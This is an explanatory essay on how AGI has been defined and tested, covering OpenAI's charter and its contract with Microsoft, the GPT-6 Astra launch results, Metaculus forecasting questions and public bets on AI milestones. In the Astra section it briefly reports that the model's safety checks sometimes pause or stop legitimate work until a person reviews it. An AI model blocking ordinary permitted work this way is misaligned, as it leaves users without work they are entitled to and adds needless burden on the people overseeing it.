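*Summits and Goalposts* argues that a harder criterion can be legitimate even when nobody thought of it beforehand, because getting close to meeting the old criterion can reveal what it missed. The essay compares this to a climber who reaches what looked like the top and finds that the mountain continues behind it. It quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who says that AGI was a more useful term when it was far away. Today's systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'.

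Asking whether critics would have accepted their objection in advance is not always a fair test. Sometimes they couldn't have, because they hadn't yet seen a machine that had one ability without the other. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to suppose that a machine that could beat the world chess champion would also have general intelligence.

The essay's own test comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who distinguished progressive research programmes from degenerating ones. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated that planet's position, and found Neptune. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe kept adding small circles to the planets' paths, which fitted the old observations but predicted nothing new. By this standard, a critic who raises a criterion should also build a new test and predict what machines will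 do on it, because only explaining why the last success didn't count predicts nothing new.

ARC Prize meets this standard reasonably well. Version 3 implied that models approaching human level on still puzzles could fail almost completely at interactive games, and GPT-5.5 did, scoring 0.43%. A prediction about work would be more useful. If the games measure how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar, Astra should need much less training than GPT-5.5 to become competent at a new job. A call centre could check this in about a week by giving both models Ng's test.

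## How AI companies define and declare AGI

Critics of AI have sometimes raised a criterion after a machine met it. AI companies have a reason to lower the criteria, because announcing artificial general intelligence (AGI) can impress customers and investors. For several years OpenAI also had a contractual reason, since reaching AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights to its technology. OpenAI published a definition in 2018, long before it had a product that anyone might call AGI, so outsiders can compare its later claims with that definition.

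### The charter, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The wording has stayed the same since at least March 2019, according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). To test whether a machine meets the definition, someone would have to make each phrase measurable.

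"Highly autonomous" refers to how little human help a system needs. A tester could record the time people spend instructing, checking and correcting the system for each hour of work it takes over. The charter sets no limit on this time, so a system that needs ten minutes of help per hour might or might not qualify.

"Systems" is plural, so a large collection of special-purpose machines could arguably meet the definition, as it could pass Nilsson's employment test.

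The charter's phrase "outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans. It also means doing better than them, so a tester using GDPval would have to count only wins, not ties. The charter doesn't mention cost either, so a machine that did slightly better work than people at ten times the price would qualify, while one that did equally good work at a tenth of the price wouldn't, even though it would replace far more workers.

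"Most" presumably means more than half, and "economically valuable" suggests weighting work by what people earn for it. Physical work should count, since people such as roofers and nursing assistants are paid for it. If desk work accounted for 60% of all pay, AI without robots would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of desk work to cover more than half of the total. If desk work accounted for less than half, such an AI could not qualify.

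The weights also need a date. Suppose machines outperform people at work that earns $55 of every $100 in wages, and competition then cuts the price of that work by 90%. The work is now worth $5.50, against $45 for everything else, so the machines' share falls from 55% to 11%. The machines would then fail a criterion they had already met. A tester could avoid this by always using the wages of one year, such as 2018.

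### OpenAI's other definitions

OpenAI has also described AGI in ways that would require different tests. When it announced Microsoft's first investment in July 2019, OpenAI described a system that could master a field to "the world-expert level", and more fields than any one person, like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to systems "generally smarter than humans", a quality that testers might measure with difficult problems instead of jobs.

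OpenAI (2025), in a court filing against Elon Musk, one of its founders, shortened the definition to artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". Taken literally, this would include a chess computer, but the phrase comes from an introductory summary, and the lawyers probably didn't intend it as a criterion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". *agi (disambiguation)* calls this version particularly weak. This version doesn't require a system to do better work than a person or to succeed in most fields. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeated the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but didn't define the term.

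OpenAI already had two standards for AGI in 2019. That year's announcement set the standard at the level of world experts such as Marie Curie, but the charter, published a year earlier, doesn't require world experts. OpenAI has kept the lower standard in its charter and added several looser versions elsewhere. Comparing only the announcement with Altman's description of an ordinary worker could therefore give the false impression that the standard had fallen.

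### How much AGI was worth to Microsoft

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI planned to cover its costs by licensing what it called "pre-AGI technologies". Under the agreement, Microsoft's commercial rights would end when OpenAI achieved AGI. The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the court case between Musk and Altman. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This is the charter's wording except that "system" is singular, so the contract arguably required one machine with the skills of many occupations.

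OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). Easily met criteria would have allowed OpenAI to withhold its newest models from Microsoft or negotiate a better price for them, while strict criteria would have allowed Microsoft to keep using them in its products. But OpenAI had a reason to be careful, because Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in it and would probably have gone to court over a doubtful announcement.

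A later agreement reportedly added a profit threshold. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, in a report Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as a condition in addition to outperforming people at most work.

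The condition is a poor test of whether machines can replace workers, though it makes sense as a rule about repayment, since Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI could pay back its investors. If three companies sold machines that could do every job, a price war might leave all three with small profits. A company that sold a mediocre chatbot to billions of people might eventually earn $100 billion.

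The phrase "ability to generate" also left room for dispute, because OpenAI could have cited forecast profits instead of profits it had already earned. *agi (disambiguation)* compares the $100 billion with Apple's profit in a single year, which makes the target look higher than it was, because the $100 billion was a total over many years. OpenAI was still far from reaching it, since it was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

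In October 2025 the two companies signed a new agreement. As OpenAI (2025) explained, an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Three other things still depended on the declaration:

- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI.
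- Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.

OpenAI therefore still gained from a low bar for AGI, but less than before. Microsoft's interests were more mixed because it now owned about 27% of the company. For every dollar that OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would have lost a dollar and gained back perhaps 27 cents through its shares. Declaring AGI would also have lifted limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI from OpenAI's technology.

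The expert panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration of AGI, but OpenAI still decided when to make one. Scientific American asked how the experts would recognise human-level intelligence. The announcement didn't specify what sample of work they would use, which humans they would compare AI with, or what threshold it had to meet. The experts might have had to choose these criteria themselves, even though their decision would determine which company got the money.

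They apparently never had to. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the contract's definition of AGI and its process for determining whether AGI had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and both Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was gone.

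| Agreement | Who decided that AGI had arrived | What would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights would end |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's commercial rights would end |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with verification by a panel | Revenue payments, exclusivity and research access would end |
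| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms |

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. The $100 billion condition is a strong example. The charter is a weaker one, because OpenAI wrote it before it had a contract with Microsoft.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Company leaders have alternated between dismissing the term and using it. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed the idea of his company claiming an AGI milestone. In August Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". The Decoder pointed out that their companies then made AGI central to a deal worth billions.

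Altman had a reasonable point, since there may never be a clear date when AGI arrives if AI improves at different kinds of work at different times. But the goal he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred was no clearer. They wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and said they would "define what that means" at that point, which would let them choose a criterion that their system already meets.

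OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. By then, the published terms no longer tied any payment to AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Gizmodo quotes him predicting, more cautiously, that people would look back in a couple of years and conclude that AGI had arrived around this time, perhaps with this model.

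OpenAI didn't officially call Astra AGI, as Android Authority noted. ARC Prize, whose puzzles supplied one of the launch's most impressive results, said it wasn't claiming this either. Brockman's statement therefore gave OpenAI much of the publicity of a declaration without committing it to a criterion. Under the October 2025 agreement, the expert panel would have had to check a formal declaration, but after April 2026 nobody outside the company had to.

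### What other companies call their goal

Google DeepMind's grid of AGI levels is more specific than OpenAI's charter about which humans AI is compared with, but it sets a lower standard for the work because it doesn't require physical tasks. It also doesn't require autonomy, so a system that needs a person to direct every step could qualify.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei avoids the term AGI because he considers it too religious and too close to science fiction. He prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", according to *agi (disambiguation)*. The second phrase is easier to test because it names occupations, but it covers a small part of all paid work. A machine could meet that standard without being able to wash a patient, for example. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI, so no result could show that Meta had reached it or fallen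 short.

Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* says AGI once meant a machine that could do any human task, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics fell behind, it says, most people in the field limited the term to tasks done at a computer, and later to most of the economically valuable ones. The article dates the term to the mid-20th century, but Scientific American credits the physicist Mark Gubrud with introducing it in 1997, so the article's account of the original meaning may be unreliable. Still, the latest definition it describes matches a common misreading of OpenAI's charter. Fortune, for example, wrote that OpenAI had defined AGI as AI that performs most economically valuable "cognitive" tasks at least as well as a person. The charter doesn't limit the work to cognitive tasks, and it requires machines to do better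 than people.

### Have companies lowered the bar?

Andrew Ng has accused companies of lowering the bar for AGI. Musser makes a similar claim in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American. He writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and humans after every advance to keep the two apart, but the leading AI companies now try to erase it.

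The strongest evidence for this comes from what company leaders say. Altman's "human level, in many fields" is easier to meet than the charter's definition, and Brockman's remarks include no standard. The written record is less clear, because OpenAI has never weakened the charter's definition, and the profit condition in its contract with Microsoft made AGI harder to declare.

People who make this charge also assume that AGI used to have a stricter meaning. In the early 2000s Ben Goertzel described systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones, but he didn't require them to outperform anyone. OpenAI's charter has a demanding standard of performance but doesn't require self-understanding. Its definition is less strict only if self-understanding is harder for machines to achieve than that level of performance.

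Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, gives the best defense of the companies. He distinguishes how many things a system can do from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general though barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI already existed, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, critics made the standard stricter when they began to use AGI to mean superhuman intelligence, and companies that announce AGI now are, if anything, doing so late.

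This is a fair reply to someone who thinks general intelligence has to be superhuman, but it doesn't help a company whose own definition requires superhuman performance at most work. OpenAI could openly adopt the older meaning, but AGI would then imply very little about jobs, because a system can be general and still do everything too badly to replace anyone. Other early users of the term also disagree with Agüera y Arcas. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system should learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do.

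Would OpenAI have agreed in 2018 that Astra's launch results would be enough? The charter gives good reason to think it wouldn't.

### Astra's launch results and the charter

Astra's launch announcement contains some evidence of autonomy. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives credit for partly finished tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. When a user doesn't answer a question, Astra can continue with sensible assumptions, but it waits for a decision when the consequences are large, as a good junior employee would. But OpenAI acknowledges that its safety checks sometimes pause or stop legitimate work, and a person may then have to review the next step. A tester measuring autonomy would have to include that time.

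The evidence that Astra outperforms people is weaker. The score tables compare it with five other AI models but not with human workers. ARC-AGI-3 did include a human comparison, but it uses games that people aren't paid to solve. Goertzel told Musser that he could do all the things Astra does, but Astra does them faster. He meant this partly as a criticism, but an employer might well count speed as better performance.

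The results also don't show success at most work, even work done at a computer. On AutomationBench, Astra scored more than twice as high as the previous model, but below 50%. It scored 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks and 50% on its design tasks. These scores don't prove that Astra is worse than people, because the tasks may be unusually hard and professionals might also do badly on them. But if desk work accounts for 60% of pay, Astra would have to outperform people at 83% of it to do so at most work overall, and the results in the tables are far from showing that.

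OpenAI's own table also complicates dating AGI to Astra. Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63.1, Claude Fable 5 62.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. Astra leads on many of the other tests in the table, so it may still be the most capable model overall. But if general ability at this level is enough for AGI, Anthropic has about as good a claim to it.

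None of the launch tests involves lifting, building, cleaning or caring for anyone. The charter describes systems that already outperform people, so OpenAI could not meet it by arguing that an AI this capable will soon be able to control robots. To claim AGI by its own definition, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with workers in a sample of occupations weighted by pay, including physical ones, and count every hour of human help.

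## Bets and forecasting questions with criteria fixed in advance

People who bet on AI agree on a written criterion, a judge and a date before anyone knows the result. Neither side can then change the criterion alone, and the date stops a forecaster from saying indefinitely that a prediction will soon come true. By contrast, OpenAI's president could welcome people to the AGI era without saying what would prove him wrong.

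These precautions can't guarantee that the criterion measures what the two sides disagree about, or that people will interpret a word such as "reliably" the same way. A loser can pay up and still say the test was bad, and sometimes nobody runs the test at all.

### What the two Metaculus questions require

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has had two questions about general AI open since 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has easier conditions than *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

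| Question | Condition | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, once offered in a chatbot contest | Arguably met |
| Weakly general AI | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to | Met |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam, working from images of the pages | Score almost certainly met |
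| Weakly general AI | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | No public demonstration found |
| General AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine | No public demonstration found |
| General AI | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent kit, from written instructions | No public demonstration found |
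| General AI | Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | Met |
| General AI | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, on the first try | Unclear, because developers now rarely report this benchmark |

Both questions also require a single unified system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem, which rules out a program that simply switches between specialised ones. A trader on the prediction site Manifold bet against weakly general AI in the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of this requirement and the video game requirement.

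The game may remain an obstacle simply because companies have little reason to run the test. A model may also have read guides to the game, and the wording doesn't specify whether using them would count as learning the game.

Assembling the model car is the only physical task on either list. One success is enough, so a robot that failed 49 times before completing a kit would qualify. The developer could also train the robot on the same kit, whereas Epoch AI's furniture test requires an unfamiliar table. Building the car would be impressive, but it would be weak evidence that the robot could do a construction worker's job.

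A developer can also meet the criteria by stating confidently and credibly that its system satisfies them. It must claim success on these particular conditions, so OpenAI's talk of an AGI era isn't enough.

### How the wording and the dates moved

The conditions have stayed mostly the same. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* contains the original version of the easier question, which now refers to "weakly general AI". The renaming is defensible because the original text already described its bar as somewhat low. The original also required the training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams. Metaculus has apparently dropped that limit, which would be nearly impossible to check for a model trained on much of the internet.

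The harder question has become slightly easier. An earlier version, preserved in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, required at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as the 90% average. By March 2026 only the average remained, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The reason for the change is unclear, but a good reason would be that some MMLU subjects, notably virology, contain many faulty questions, so even a machine that knew the subject perfectly might have scored below 75%.

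The median forecasts moved much more than the wording did.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The forecast date for weakly general AI had already moved a long way before August 2025. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than forecast in early 2020. The date then moved later, before moving almost ten months earlier between June and October 2026. Over the same period, the date for general AI moved 27 months earlier, to more than a decade before the surveyed researchers' date for HLMI. That gap partly reflects different criteria, since assembling one model car is far easier than doing every task.

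The latest forecast on Metaculus gives a 25% chance that weakly general AI arrived by September 23, 2026, a month before the date of the forecast. The official arrival date can be in the past because it will be the day a developer first described the qualifying system, even if the system is only shown to qualify later. Some forecasters may think that GPT-6 Astra or another existing model will turn out to qualify, while others may not have updated their answers.

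These medians therefore combine forecasters' beliefs about AI with their guesses about whether anyone will run the tests and how Metaculus will apply its rules, so a ten-month shift doesn't necessarily mean that their expectations for AI have moved by ten months.

### Three bets and an offer

| Parties | The believer in AI wins if | Stakes | Judge | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor (2002) | A computer passes their version of the Turing test | $20,000, for charity | Three judges chosen by a committee | End of 2029 |
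| Matthew Barnett and Bryan Caplan (2023) | AI gets an A on at least five of six economics exams | $500 each | Caplan, with an appeal to another economist | January 30, 2029 |
| Gary Marcus's offer to Elon Musk (2022) | AI can do at least three of five tasks | $500,000 | None agreed | End of 2029 |
| Miles Brundage and Gary Marcus (2024) | AI can do at least eight of ten tasks | $20,000 from Brundage or $2,000 from Marcus, for charity | A panel both sides accept | End of 2027 |

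Kurzweil, an inventor known for his forecasts about AI, bet Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Each side appoints one committee member, and those two choose a third. The committee then picks three judges and three people to compete with the computer. Each judge chats by text with each of the four for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

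Even with these rules, luck could decide the bet. Suppose a computer is indistinguishable from a person, and judges recognise real people as human two-thirds of the time, as they did in one of Jones and Bergen's experiments. The computer would convince at least two of the three judges in only 74% of trials, and it would still have to pass the ranking. The rules require at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. If the committee set that number after the trials, its choice could determine the winner.

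Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change a rule if it is inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's intent. They may need to change the definition of a human. It excludes anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by a machine, even by "the use of an external computer", so if they applied it literally, hardly anyone could serve as a judge in 2029.

No official session seems to have taken place, and GPT-4.5's success in five-minute chats doesn't meet the two-hour requirement. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) describes an earlier dispute over Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose promoters claimed it had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil rejected the claim, although accepting it would have helped his side.

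Caplan's *AI Bet!* sets out the terms of a bet between Caplan, an economist, and Barnett, an AI researcher. Barnett will choose an AI to take Caplan's six most recent midterms, with one attempt at each. Alex Tabarrok, another economist, can throw out an exam if he considers it flawed or the grading unfair. ChatGPT had earned a D on Caplan's labour economics exam, but within months the bet seemed nearly over.

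Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, where an A required 60. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected only a C that year. He first suspected that his blog post about the exam had entered the training data, but *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 also got an A on an exam he had just written.

Caplan didn't concede, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That estimate was reasonable, since a machine with a 90% chance of an A on each exam has an 11% chance of getting fewer than five As out of six. No settlement seems to have been announced since. Caplan will write and grade the exams that decide his own bet, so the appeal to Tabarrok matters. But the written criterion changed his mind long before the deadline, and he has already admitted that his general scepticism about new technology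 misled him here.

### Marcus's five tasks, then ten

Musk had said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. Marcus responded with five things he thought AI still wouldn't be able to do by then:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
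- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) announced the final stake, which other people had helped to raise, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk doesn't seem to have accepted. Only the cooking task describes a physical job, and it still looks difficult, since Epoch AI's 2026 review placed even simple home cooking at the early research stage. But Musk could have won without it, because three tasks would have been enough.

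Marcus's later bet leaves out cooking altogether. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage explain that they didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and that Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had paid less attention to robotics. They kept the other four tasks, in some cases reworded, and added six:

- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions
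- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help
- make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help

AI can fail only two tasks, so it has to reach the standard of at least one of the three prizes, which is much harder than doing an ordinary desk job. Brundage also gave Marcus ten-to-one odds, which would make financial sense only if he were at least 91% sure of winning. But both men have promised to donate whoever wins, so the result will mainly decide which charities receive the money.

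In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. That forecast is old, and the bet remains open. No panel of judges seems to have been announced.

Marcus and Brundage have clarified some of the terms since making the bet. Obituaries should match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they limited it to proofs that rely mainly on results already in a computer-readable library. The AI now has to convert proofs from 20 papers in different areas of mathematics without any failures. They left the number of extra pages it may need to read from other papers as "N [TBA]". Both sides agreed to these changes long before the deadline, so they are much less suspect than changes made after a machine had passed.

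### Judging 10,000 lines of code

Suppose the judges test the programming task by asking for an appointment system for a medical clinic. They could choose the clinic after the developer had finished preparing the AI, and let the clinic's manager describe what the clinic needs. The judges would record all human help, run tests that the developer hadn't seen, and let the clinic use the program for three months. The judges decide the result, but they may consult anyone, such as a security expert.

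The panel would still have to interpret several words in the task.

| Words | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Reliably" | Every one of 20 programs works | One program works |
| "Bug-free" | Nobody can find a fault of any kind | The program passes the agreed tests |
| "More than 10,000 lines" | A good programmer would need that many | Any 10,000 lines count, including padding |
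| "Non-expert user" | Someone who has never commissioned software | Anyone who doesn't program for a living |
| No "gluing together code from existing libraries" | The AI writes nearly everything itself | The AI may use libraries as professionals do, if it also writes 10,000 lines |

Almost no human team could meet a literal "bug-free" standard. If programmers leave one bug per thousand lines, a 10,000-line program will have about ten, and the chance that it has none is roughly 1 in 22,000. A 90% chance of having none would require an error rate of about one bug per 95,000 lines. It would be fairer for the panel to hire professionals to build the same system and require the AI's version to have no more serious faults than theirs.

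The meaning of "reliably" could decide the result too. An AI that succeeds 95% of the time would probably get at least one of 20 programs wrong, but it would have a 92% chance of getting at least 18 right. In comments on the post by Marcus and Brundage, one reader warned that the bet was open to cherry-picking because it didn't address repeatability. Another pointed out that some programs of this length are far harder to write than others.

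The bet's suggested limit is about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. At that limit, a 10,000-line program could cost $100 a line, so a pass wouldn't show that AI was cheaper than a programmer. The judges would also have to check that people spent the ten person-weeks preparing the AI, not fixing its bugs.

### Precise criteria and broad ones

It is easy to check whether a model has averaged 90% on MMLU, but a model can do that without being able to hold down a job. Caplan's exams have the same weakness. GPT-4 got an A in 2023, yet more than two years later AI agents still failed nearly all the projects on the Remote Labor Index. The harder Metaculus list may also be too easy. In a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the first system to meet the list's criteria would fall short of what the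 market's creator would call AGI.

Barnett had trouble with precise criteria in an earlier bet, in which he took the sceptical side. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes his and Tamay Besiroglu's bet that AI would reach no more than one of several milestones by 2026. One milestone was a score above 80% on every MMLU task. Barnett later said that he hadn't thought carefully enough about the milestones, and that existing trends already pointed to a loss. He also admitted that he had underestimated how fast AI would progress.

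A broad criterion such as "Nobel-calibre" is closer to what people care about, but it is very hard to judge by a deadline. Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery was important, while the panel for the bet between Marcus and Brundage expects to take months. Two honest judges could also both understand the rules and still disagree about a screenplay.

Official statistics can make a broad claim easier to judge. In 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet that the American economy would still be fairly normal on February 14, 2029. According to Manifold, his conditions include unemployment of no more than 18% and no occupational category losing half of its jobs. These conditions measure what happens to workers, which the exams and Marcus's tasks don't. But deBoer could lose because of a severe recession even if AI had replaced nobody, and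 he could win because employers were slow to adopt capable machines. The word "category" also needs defining, because it could mean one of 23 broad groups or one of more than 800 detailed occupations, some of which are so small that they could lose half their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

Some bets reduce the trade-off by fixing the procedure and leaving the content open. Kurzweil and Kapor specified how long the interviews last and how the judges vote, but the judges can ask anything. The same approach could work for Marcus's cooking task. The two sides could agree on a time limit, a panel of diners and the number of kitchens, say 20, then pick the kitchens at random on the day so that nobody could train the robot in them. They would still have to agree on how many meals the robot could get wrong and still pass.
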